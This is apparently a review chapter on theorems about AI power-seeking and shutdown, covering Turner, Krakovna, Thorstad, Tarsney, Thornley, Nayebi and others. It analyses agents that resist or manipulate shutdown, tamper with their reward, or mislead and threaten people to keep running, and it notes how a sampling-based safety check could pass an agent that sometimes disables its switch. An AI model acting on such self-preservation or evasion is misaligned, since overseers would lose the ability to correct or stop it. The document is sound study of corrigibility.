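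In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption. They treat decision-making as a procedure with adjustable settings, which might be utilities, a training reward or a number. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If n different rearrangements do this without producing the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first (Theorem 3.6). In the four-outcome example, n is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

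The theorem covers optimal agents, agents that pick an outcome at random, and simple learners that try each option a limited number of times. It does not cover a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches rooms full of traps for treasure. Suppose the training reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. A learning algorithm too weak to leave the first room will stay there however the designer sets the rewards. A stronger one can stay and take a key, or explore three more rooms and also find a sword. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power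 over people.

Whether most settings favour survival depends on what the settings control. Suppose the player has five available moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings assign values to final outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. If they assign values directly to the five moves, most settings favour one of the four that lead to death. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this difference and regard retargetability over moves as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

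Replacing optimality with retargetability makes the theorem much more general, but anyone who applies it now has to show that a particular training process is retargetable over outcomes. Even for this one video game, the arguments take several pages and are partly informal.

### Goals compatible with training

Counting every rearrangement of a reward function ignores the effect of training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only training-compatible goals, which are those for which the agent's behaviour is optimal in every state it visited during training. In the game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both compatible. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the compatible goals, each with equal probability.

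The agent then meets a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others keep it running. No state has a negative reward. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly.

A training-compatible goal under which shutting down is best becomes one that favours staying on if the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit. The agent must be patient enough for the rewards from repeated visits to outweigh a single immediate reward. For a state that it can visit every ten steps, the discount factor must be above about 0.93. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine states the share is at least 90 per cent.

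One step of the proof needs a condition that the paper does not list. Krakovna and Kramar assume that swapping rewards among unvisited states always leaves a goal compatible with training. This can fail if the agent could have entered the new region during training but didn't. At a discount factor of 0.99, a coin that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth about 100, so it makes sense to ignore a region where shutdown gives a reward of 10 once. If a swap moves the 10 to a state that gives its reward at every step, the region is worth almost 1,000. Under the swapped goal, the agent should have left the coin, so that goal doesn't fit its behaviour in training. The theorem holds if the agent could not have reached the new region from its training states, for example because the region is a separate level of a game.

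The assumption that rewards are never negative also matters. If everything an agent could do while running had a negative reward, it would do best to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar hoped later work would relax this assumption and others, including the assumption that each compatible goal is equally likely.

### A count of goals is not a probability

In the four-outcome example, 18 of 24 orderings favour staying on. We can conclude from this that a real agent has a 75 per cent chance of staying on only if we also assume that designers and training are equally likely to produce any of the 24. Turner and colleagues noted in a footnote that some orderings may be more likely than others in practice. They also observed that designers usually try to write a good reward function, though avoiding bad reward functions may still be hard.

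Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that a risk argument would have to establish this difficulty, and that the theorems leave it open. An agent acts on the goal it has, and how it would behave under a rearranged goal doesn't affect what it does. The count is therefore relevant to real agents only if designers could easily end up with something like a rearranged reward.

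In his example, a person can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Three of the four options are harmful, so most rearrangements of the correct moral values favour harming her, but nobody concludes from this that a moderately decent person will do so.

Restricting the count to goals compatible with training doesn't fully answer Thorstad. In his later paper on the shutdown problem, he imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. If every goal that fitted their past behaviour were equally likely, the chance that they would walk away would be at most a half, and would fall with each further option. But they have already learned about theft and snakes, and what they learned carries over. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so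 a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

This is a strong objection to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Brown and Young's maze experiments also count against that assumption. The agents they trained showed patterns of preference in unfamiliar mazes that would not appear if goals were drawn evenly from all the compatible ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Suppose nine compatible goals favour staying on for every one that favours shutting down. If all are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 90 per cent. If training makes each shutdown-favouring goal 100 times as likely as each of the others, that probability falls to 9/109, or about 8 per cent.

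The objection doesn't show that training will favour shutdown. A network trained to finish long tasks might keep working when asked to shut down. Thorstad accepts that current training may give models little experience of shutdown requests, and that adding more might help. The theorem can't be used to predict how a particular model will generalise, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### How many ways there are to be off

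The count also depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the agent in the four-outcome example can choose which of five coloured lights stays lit after it switches off. If the modeller treats each light as a separate outcome, there are eight outcomes in all, and one of the five "off" outcomes ranks highest in five eighths of the orderings. Most goals now favour switching off, although nothing important has changed.

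Thorstad's version of this objection is the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

According to Thorstad, a defender of the theorem has two replies. The defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them similarly. But then the agent's behaviour depends on what it values, and counting states no longer predicts it. Alternatively, the defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could make agents harmless by building a Dreamland.

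An agent in Dreamland can still make choices, unlike an agent that is off. A defender could add this point, but the extra control matters to an agent only if its goals distinguish between the options it has there.

Turner has accepted a related limit, which is that any behaviour is optimal for some goal if goals can score whole histories of the world, and not just add up rewards for separate states. He thinks power-seeking is more common among goals with a simpler structure, such as adding up rewards over time, which is the structure his theorems assume.

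### From staying on to disempowering people

People often cite the theorems in arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, but these arguments require a much stronger conclusion than the theorems establish. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as survival, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that many agents would pursue those things. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He thinks the risk argument requires this third claim.

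Thorstad repeats a point from his objection to the informal argument, that agents can have more than one goal. He writes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank. An agent that wants to keep its options open might likewise stop well short of taking over. In his 2024 paper, he adds that the theorems concern staying switched on and keeping options open, so a further argument has to connect these to disempowering people.

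Thorstad finds the same gap in an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their agent divides resources between regions of a universe, one of which contains humanity. It takes a region's resources if it gains more elsewhere than it loses there. The result holds even if the agent cares about people, since it may still find a better use for what they have. But how much it takes depends on the weight it gives to the human region, and Thorstad sees no argument in the theorem that designers would set that weight low.

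In *Instrumental Divergence*, as Thorstad reports it, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that if one assumes little about an agent's designers, only a few tendencies follow: to preserve options and current goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow does not think that a tendency to disempower people follows from these. A world with fewer independent people also offers fewer possible interactions, so disempowering people could close off options.

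Thorstad also objects that the agents in the theorems are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it can recognise the problem, but a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it would act.

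The weaker conclusion matters on its own for corrigibility, because an agent that avoids shutdown fails the 2015 requirements even if it leaves everyone else's resources alone. Thorstad's point about the strong claim therefore undercuts one use of the theorems, while his objections to counting goals and states apply to all of them.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reformulates the idea without rewards or discounting. The agent moves through a decision tree with chance events and has a utility function over final outcomes. It has more power in one position than another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Its utility function is random in the sense that no outcome gets special treatment, no set of utilities is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

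He compares positions X and Y under four meanings of "wider":

| How the options in X compare with those in Y | How often a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X has all of Y's options and more | More often than Y |
| X extends Y's options in every direction | Practically always |
| X has all of Y's options and more, once one relabels the outcomes | At least as often as Y |
| X extends Y's options in every direction, once one relabels the outcomes | More often than Y |

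Survival fits the comparison in the top row. Once an agent is destroyed, only one set of probabilities remains. If a surviving agent could produce the same set by doing nothing, then survival adds options and removes none. This argument largely avoids the Dreamland objection because it depends on what the agent can bring about rather than how many states a modeller has drawn. Tarsney admits that the argument is somewhat idealised. People may treat a machine that refuses to switch off differently from one that obeyed, even if it then does nothing. In that case, refusing does remove an option.

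Gallow had objected that one can make it true by definition that power is valuable, for instance by defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but thinks their consequences are worth knowing. An agent that prefers the more powerful position may take some risk or give something up to reach it. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will always accept a small enough risk.

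He also proves that no such ranking can cover every pair of positions. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 4/5 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0 has an expected value of 1/2 in the first position and 3/5 in the second. Predicting which position a random agent will prefer therefore requires knowing which kind of goal is more common.

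Real choices usually involve such trade-offs, so Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive use. He expects it to predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that ability helps with nearly every goal. The thesis would predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

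One person's power in his sense also need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but who would defer to any one of them who asked for something different. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and stop deferring, one person's power starts to limit another's.

Tarsney does not argue that future AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, so his defence is a better answer to the objection about states than to the one about probability.

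### What Turner now thinks

Turner has changed his mind about what the theorems describe. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against treating reward as a trained network's goal. In a footnote to their paper from the same year, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they use "reward function" loosely to describe what a trained agent wants.

Turner has also conceded a point about the theory that he had disputed in an online exchange. Another researcher had told him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power. Turner replied that a simple model was a reasonable place to start, as long as one then considered which real-world differences to add. He later added a note to the exchange saying that he had been "very wrong to disagree".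 He called not listening to the other researcher on this point "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful.

He did not withdraw the theorems. In the same note, he wrote that they "say interesting things", but about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology" rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. That is, they apply to a system that represents possible futures in its own way, scores them and picks a plan by the scores. If those scores could easily have been different, the counting argument gives some reason to expect the system to value staying switched on. Applying this to a trained network would require showing that it plans in this way and that training leaves enough room for the scores to vary.

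Recent papers still draw on the theorems. Tarsney calls the 2021 paper the closest precedent for his positive results and cites it for the idea that power is useful for most goals. In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad lists the 2021, 2022 and 2023 results among those that people use to argue that it is hard to design a competent agent that will shut down before causing a catastrophe. He also discusses Thornley's theorems, which have a similar conclusion but don't involve counting goals.

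## Theorems that ordinary rational agents will manipulate the button

Some theorems predict how an agent will treat its shutdown button from the structure of its preferences alone, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern how many goals lead an agent to seek power. Thornley (2024) proved three theorems of the first kind in *The shutdown problem*. They suggest that an agent whose preferences meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the button, even when it must give up something it values to do so.

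The theorems describe a trained agent. Thornley doesn't assume that the agent pursues its reward, only that people can model its behaviour as if it had beliefs and preferences. The theorems therefore don't require the agent's learned goal to match its reward, but anyone who applies them to a neural network still has to find out what preferences it has, if any.

### Prevent, leave or cause

In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case people press it with probability g. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. A press shuts the agent down at once. The agent's choice affects only the chance of a press, so manipulating the button uses no time or resources.

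The agent's preferences are over trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. The First Theorem requires six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
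- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent a press, left the button alone or tried to cause a press.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
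- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower chance.

Such an agent will reliably choose to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects without a press, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one.

Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 9. The probability of a press is f = 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent it, g = 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, and h = 0.9 if it tries to cause it. Trying to prevent a press then has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, compared with 9.5 for leaving the button alone and 9.1 for trying to cause a press. If staying on were worth only 9.01, trying to prevent a press would still be worth 0.004 more than leaving the button alone.

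The proof is correct and doesn't need numerical values. The agent doesn't mind having manipulated the button, so its three actions offer the same two prospects in different proportions, and it picks the action with the largest share of the prospect it prefers. The theorem therefore covers more agents than the 2015 results on fixed payments, which assumed an expected utility maximiser.

### Why a useful agent will have a preference

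The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button press. The Second Theorem shows why this lack of preference is hard to achieve. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be exactly indifferent between them. If an agent that meets all three conditions has no preference between X and Y, any lottery it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and any lottery it ranks below one it also ranks below the other.

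In Thornley's example, an agent can have a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts in either. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It must then prefer a short life with four facts to the long life with two, and a long life with three facts to the short life with three. For each short life, there can therefore be at most one long life that leaves the agent indifferent, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life.

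An agent that didn't care how many facts it discovered could be indifferent throughout, but it wouldn't be very useful. Thornley concludes that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button and therefore often manipulate it.

"Often" slightly overstates the theorem, which counts pairs but doesn't establish which ones an agent will face. Utility indifference, which Thornley classifies as a violation of Option Set Independence, is designed to make every choice about the button one of the exceptions.

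### What a patient agent will give up

In practice, manipulating the button takes time and effort that the agent could spend on its task, which might deter it. The Third Theorem concerns how much the agent is willing to lose in order to manipulate the button.

It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness and a condition called Pareto Indifference. Under Pareto Indifference, the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if it achieves equally much at every step in both and any press comes at the same time. The agent must also be patient. In a simplified case with two steps, write ⟨i, j⟩ for achieving i now and j later. For some positive e, k and l, a patient agent prefers

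⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

That is, it will give up e now for a large enough gain later, and won't take an extra e now if the later loss is large enough. The theorem states that at least one of two preferences follows:

- it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it would give up e to avoid shutdown; or
- it prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it would give up e to bring shutdown about.

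By Completeness, the agent either prefers one of ⟨i, j⟩ and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to the other or is indifferent between them. If it ranks ⟨i, j⟩ at least as high, Transitivity implies that it is willing to avoid shutdown. If it ranks ⟨i, shutdown⟩ at least as high, Transitivity implies that it is willing to cause shutdown.

Thornley illustrates this with the fact-finder again. A minimally useful fact-finder should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and first spending a step discovering nothing. It will then give up all 50 facts at the first step to delay shutdown and discover 101 at the second. It will give up at most 50 facts if it values a fact one step away at half as much as a present one, and as many as 90 if it values that fact at nine tenths as much.

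The theorem doesn't establish how much an agent would have to sacrifice to manipulate the button. An agent counts as patient even if it would give up one fact now only for a thousand later, and a modest sacrifice might deter such an agent. Thornley thinks training impatient agents with a discounted reward is promising, but every reduction in patience makes the agent less useful. People would also have to ensure that manipulating the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

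### Which condition could a designer break?

Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to design. To be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of their conditions. For each condition, he asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

An agent seems to need Better Chances to act sensibly under uncertainty. It may be able to violate Transitivity, but it is hard to see how this would make it easier to shut down. Utility indifference, which violates Option Set Independence, shows some promise, though the 2015 designs had the faults that Soares and colleagues described. Thornley later chose to drop Completeness.

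Thornley dismisses violations of Backward Induction more quickly, because an agent that doesn't think even one step ahead would be of little use. Hudson's design suggests that he dismissed them too quickly. Its myopic agent can still plan, even though it scores actions as if it would refuse every shutdown request, and not by what it predicts will happen. Thornley expected an agent without any patience to appear to flail wildly, but Hudson's agent is impatient only about a reward that already takes long-term consequences into account.

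The most natural condition to challenge is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. A trainer could put an agent in a situation where it can block someone's access to the button, then reward it for not doing so. Thornley has two doubts about this.

He first doubts that the aversion would be general enough. A capable agent could also mislead people about its behaviour, threaten them, enlist other agents, build a decoy button or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. A trainer could penalise each of these methods and still produce an agent that avoids only those methods. There is no simple formula for what counts as manipulation, and Thornley thinks nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell a general aversion from a collection of specific ones. He also doubts that the aversion would be strong enough. It might hold throughout training and then fail when the agent finds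 an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

These are reasons to withhold confidence in such training, but they don't show that it fails. They also apply to other conditions, since a trained violation of Completeness could turn out too narrow or too weak. Thornley concludes that aversion to manipulation can be at most part of a solution.

### What changes when someone asks the agent to stop

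Thorstad accepts Thornley's derivation for the sake of argument but objects to how people use it in arguments about catastrophe. The First Theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad uses his dog to show how a request can change what an agent prefers. When the dog picks up something foul on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but once Thorstad asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does.

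Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may request a shutdown, and the request changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running normally is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, staying on is worth 8.99. If an urgent request raises that estimate to 5 per cent, staying on is worth −40.5. The agent now prefers that the button be pressed, and by the First Theorem it will try to make that happen.

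A request also changes the trajectories that the agent compares. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thorstad argues that trainers would need to instil a special aversion to tampering only if the agent were already disposed to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but Thorstad argues that this difficulty doesn't imply that the agent will ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

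The argument about beliefs is essentially the same as the off-switch game's, as Thorstad notes, and it has the same weakness. It requires the agent to agree with people about which outcomes are catastrophic. Carey's robot with the sign error learned what the human preferred and still carried on. The argument about respect requires an agent that already gives some weight to people's wishes. Thorstad argues that those who expect disaster must argue that agents will lack these traits, and Thornley's theorems don't supply that argument.

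In Thorstad's enlarged model, the person speaks before the agent acts. An agent that acted first could still try to prevent the request, which both the 2015 requirements and Thorstad's version of the problem forbid. An agent that valued requests as information would want to hear them, but one that merely obeyed them might not.

Thorstad also misstates the premise Better Chances. His version requires only that a higher chance of a preferred outcome be at least as good as a lower one, so an agent could satisfy it and still leave the button alone. His objection doesn't depend on this mistake.

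### Putting the instruction above the task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a similar idea to design an agent. It summarises Thornley as having proved that, in a standard decision-theoretic framework, agents can't be both shutdownable and useful. This overstates his claim by leaving out its conditions. The paper then rederives his first two results from its own assumption that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task. Under this assumption, an agent's total utility is the utility of the task plus a fixed amount for being on or off, and that amount favours the same state whatever the person has just said.

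Benavoli and colleagues propose making the agent's preference about shutdown depend on the instruction, so that it prefers to shut down when told "shut down" and to stay on when told "don't shut down". They also use a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If obeying were instead worth a fixed 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 would justify disobedience. They admit that an agent would find it hard to learn such a preference from data about people's choices.

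Giving one goal strict priority over the others, known as having lexicographic preferences, does not by itself avoid Thornley's First Theorem, because the theorem does not assume that enough of one good can outweigh another. An agent that ranked staying on above everything else would have lexicographic preferences, and it would prevent the button from being pressed. The solution depends on what the agent ranks first, and an agent that ranks obedience first still needs a reason to let people give the instruction.

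*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, cites Thornley's theorems more carefully, as results about agents that meet seemingly modest conditions. It adds that, in practice, the lexicographic proposal requires surrounding infrastructure that can handle the move to a safe state.

### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Thornley's theorems concern preferences. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University gives an impossibility result about rewards. It covers agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards in a partially observed environment, or POMDP, with three special features:

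- an action OFF, which leads permanently to a state with no reward;
- an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward;
- some states that people regard as catastrophic but in which the agent's reward is positive.

Proposition 1 states that no single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 requirements across the whole class of such environments.

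The argument about REWIRE is sound. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that never tampers can collect at most 10 in total. If REWIRE sets every reward to 2.1, using it is worth 21, so the agent tampers and abandons its normal goal. The designer can't prevent this by choosing other rewards, because REWIRE is defined to give higher rewards than any they choose.

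The other two parts of the proof are weaker. The part about shutdown shows that the agent won't choose OFF if carrying on scores higher. Without REWIRE, a designer could make OFF score higher by giving a negative reward for every step the agent takes after a shutdown request. The agent might then try to stop the request from arriving, which is the problem from 2015. The part about catastrophe adds a resource that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state and that is worth half the rewired reward. But REWIRE gives twice the reward, so where both are available the best policy is to tamper and ignore the resource.

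The proof of impossibility therefore depends almost entirely on the REWIRE action. An agent has a reason to take that action only if it counts whatever reward it will receive after tampering. Omohundro's chess robot and Holtman's agent judge such a change by their present goals, so they have a reason to refuse it. Proposition 1 is best read as a result about agents that maximise a reward signal they can tamper with.

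It also requires a discount factor above zero, so it doesn't contradict Hudson's claim that a single transformed reward meets four of the five requirements for a myopic agent, whose discount factor is zero.

### Checking whether an agent will ever misbehave

Nayebi also considers an agent whose code an attacker has changed. Proposition 4 states that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general method can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and disables the off switch if the program stops. A method that could always tell whether such agents will violate corrigibility could therefore also solve the halting problem.

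The undecidability result is correct, but it has little to do with corrigibility in particular. By the same argument, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print the letter Q. The result rules out a checker that works for every agent over unlimited time. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe, especially if its designers built it to make the proof easy.

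Nayebi claims that checking whether an agent is safe becomes tractable if one looks only a limited number of steps ahead. This is plausible when neither the agent nor its environment is random, since one can run them and watch. The proof doesn't establish it for random behaviour. Proposition 5 defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within the limit, but the test in the proof estimates that chance from sample runs and passes any agent whose estimate is below a quarter. An agent that disabled its switch in one run out of ten would usually pass.

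### Five objectives in strict order

Nayebi's positive design gives the agent five objectives:

1. **Deference:** it gains a point for waiting for approval, and loses one for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** it loses points for changing the chance that a shutdown would work.
3. **Truthfulness:** it gains a point if all its messages are true, and loses one if any is false.
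4. **Low impact:** it loses points for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **The task:** it gains or loses a bounded amount for its ordinary work.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that no gain on a lower-weighted term can make up for a failure on a higher-weighted one. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible penalty for impact is 0.5. The weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits for approval but does as badly as possible on everything else scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. An agent that acts without approval but does as well as possible on everything else scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

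Theorem 1 shows that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. This holds even in the cases Garber and colleagues found where an ideal assistant would act without asking. The proof is correct, but much of the conclusion is built into the game, which gives the largest reward for waiting and carries out the human's decision once the agent has waited. The agent also has to ask before every action, even trivial ones.

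Corrigibility in this sense doesn't guarantee that people benefit. In another of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but an inattentive overseer always approves, so the agent meets the requirements and still does harm. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes, as Carey and Everitt did, that the overseer stops harmful actions and that shutting down is safe.

Nayebi presents the design as a way around Proposition 1 because it replaces one reward with five, but a weighted sum of five rewards is still one reward. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* acknowledges that it combines the objectives linearly, but argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the no-go result. The gaps stop the task from outweighing safety, but they don't help against REWIRE, which gives a reward more than twice the largest value of the whole sum.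 The workshop version also penalises changes to the agent's own objectives, but REWIRE would replace that penalty along with the rest of the reward. The design works in the off-switch game because that game has no action like REWIRE.

### What the design assumes about learning

No one can write exact formulas for truthfulness or impact in the real world, so an agent would have to learn them. Theorem 2 bounds the chance that an agent with imperfectly learned objectives acts without approval, lies or has avoidable impact. With the weights above, the bound is 3.2 times a measure of total error, so an error of 0.05 gives a bound of 16 per cent and an error of 0.01 gives about 3 per cent.

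That measure of error includes how far the agent falls short of the best possible score on the true objectives. Assuming that this shortfall is small means assuming that training has already produced an agent that does nearly as well as possible on deference, honesty and the rest, which is most of what a developer would want to know. The measure also includes the largest error in the learned objectives over all possible histories, but the paper's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is an average. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a rare situation, such as the first time it could disable its switch unnoticed.

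The guarantee for games with many rounds is narrower still. Theorem 3 requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds by giving it up now. Nayebi states in the appendix that this is possible for discount factors below one third at best, and suggests clipping the rewards of more patient agents, but doesn't prove that this works. The true limit is lower, because the weights on the top three objectives must exceed the fourth weight, and they also increase the possible later gains. In the most favourable case, the first four weights are close to 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the task's weight is negligible. The smallest margin is then about 1, and the bound on later gains is 10γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The margin exceeds this bound only if γ is below 1/11.

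An agent with that discount factor values a reward in the next round at 9 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward two rounds away at less than 1 per cent. Nayebi's proof therefore covers only very impatient agents. Given Thornley's Third Theorem, we would expect such agents to be easier to control and less useful.

The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 1/12, five rounds multiply the error by more than 22,000. The accompanying guarantee that people benefit holds only if there is no error and every safe round earns the maximum possible from the task.

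Nayebi first called the design implementable and suggested signals developers could use for each objective, such as a language model's probability of producing a stop token as a measure of deference. In the workshop version, Nayebi is more cautious and says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### What each design gives up

Thornley's theorems are impossible to escape only for agents that meet all their conditions. Nayebi's Proposition 1 rules out one reward function for a whole class of environments, though a given reward may work well in an environment where the agent can't tamper with it. His Proposition 4 rules out a universal method of checking. None of these results shows that a useful agent that accepts shutdown can't exist, and each proposed design rejects a particular premise:

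| Design | Premise it rejects | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's utility indifference | Preferences don't depend on the available options | A correction term that doesn't reward gambling or neglect |
| Hudson | The agent judges actions by what it predicts will happen | Some cost to every way of blocking requests |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Preferences about shutdown don't depend on the instruction | A way to learn that dependence |
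| Nayebi's five objectives | The agent doesn't care whether it manipulates the button | Accurate learned objectives and no way to tamper with them |
| Thornley's later proposal | Completeness | Training that produces the right gaps in the agent's preferences |

*The Law of Stop* describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer that accepts the First Theorem and uses it to design an agent whose main goal is its own shutdown. The agent would try to get the button pressed, so its designers would have to make useful work the easiest way for it to get switched off.

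## Incomplete preferences: agents that do not rank long lives against short ones

Thornley gives up one of the conditions in his theorems, Completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two options or hold them exactly equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an agent that cares how well its run goes but has no preference about how long the run lasts. He means it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an agent want what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

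Both of those aims depend on complicated human preferences. A trainer has to distinguish an agent that stays on because it does its job of satisfying the user from one that resists shutdown by manipulating the user. The length of a run is much easier to observe, so Thornley expects a condition about length to be easier to train.

### Choosing at random between lengths

An agent satisfies Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between trajectories of different lengths. Two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps in both. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

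An agent can choose at random between two options without valuing them equally. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take the mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, which need different utilities. A large enough change to one option would give a person a preference. Thornley, for example, would take the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. A POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much either changes, so it would choose at random between a short run with one paperclip and a long run with a million.

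This is how the proposal avoids his Second Theorem. A fact-finding agent with complete preferences must prefer one life to the other in most pairs of a short and a long life, but a POST agent has no preference in any such pair. Between lives of the same length, it still prefers the one in which it discovers more facts.

### Why the agent won't pay for more time

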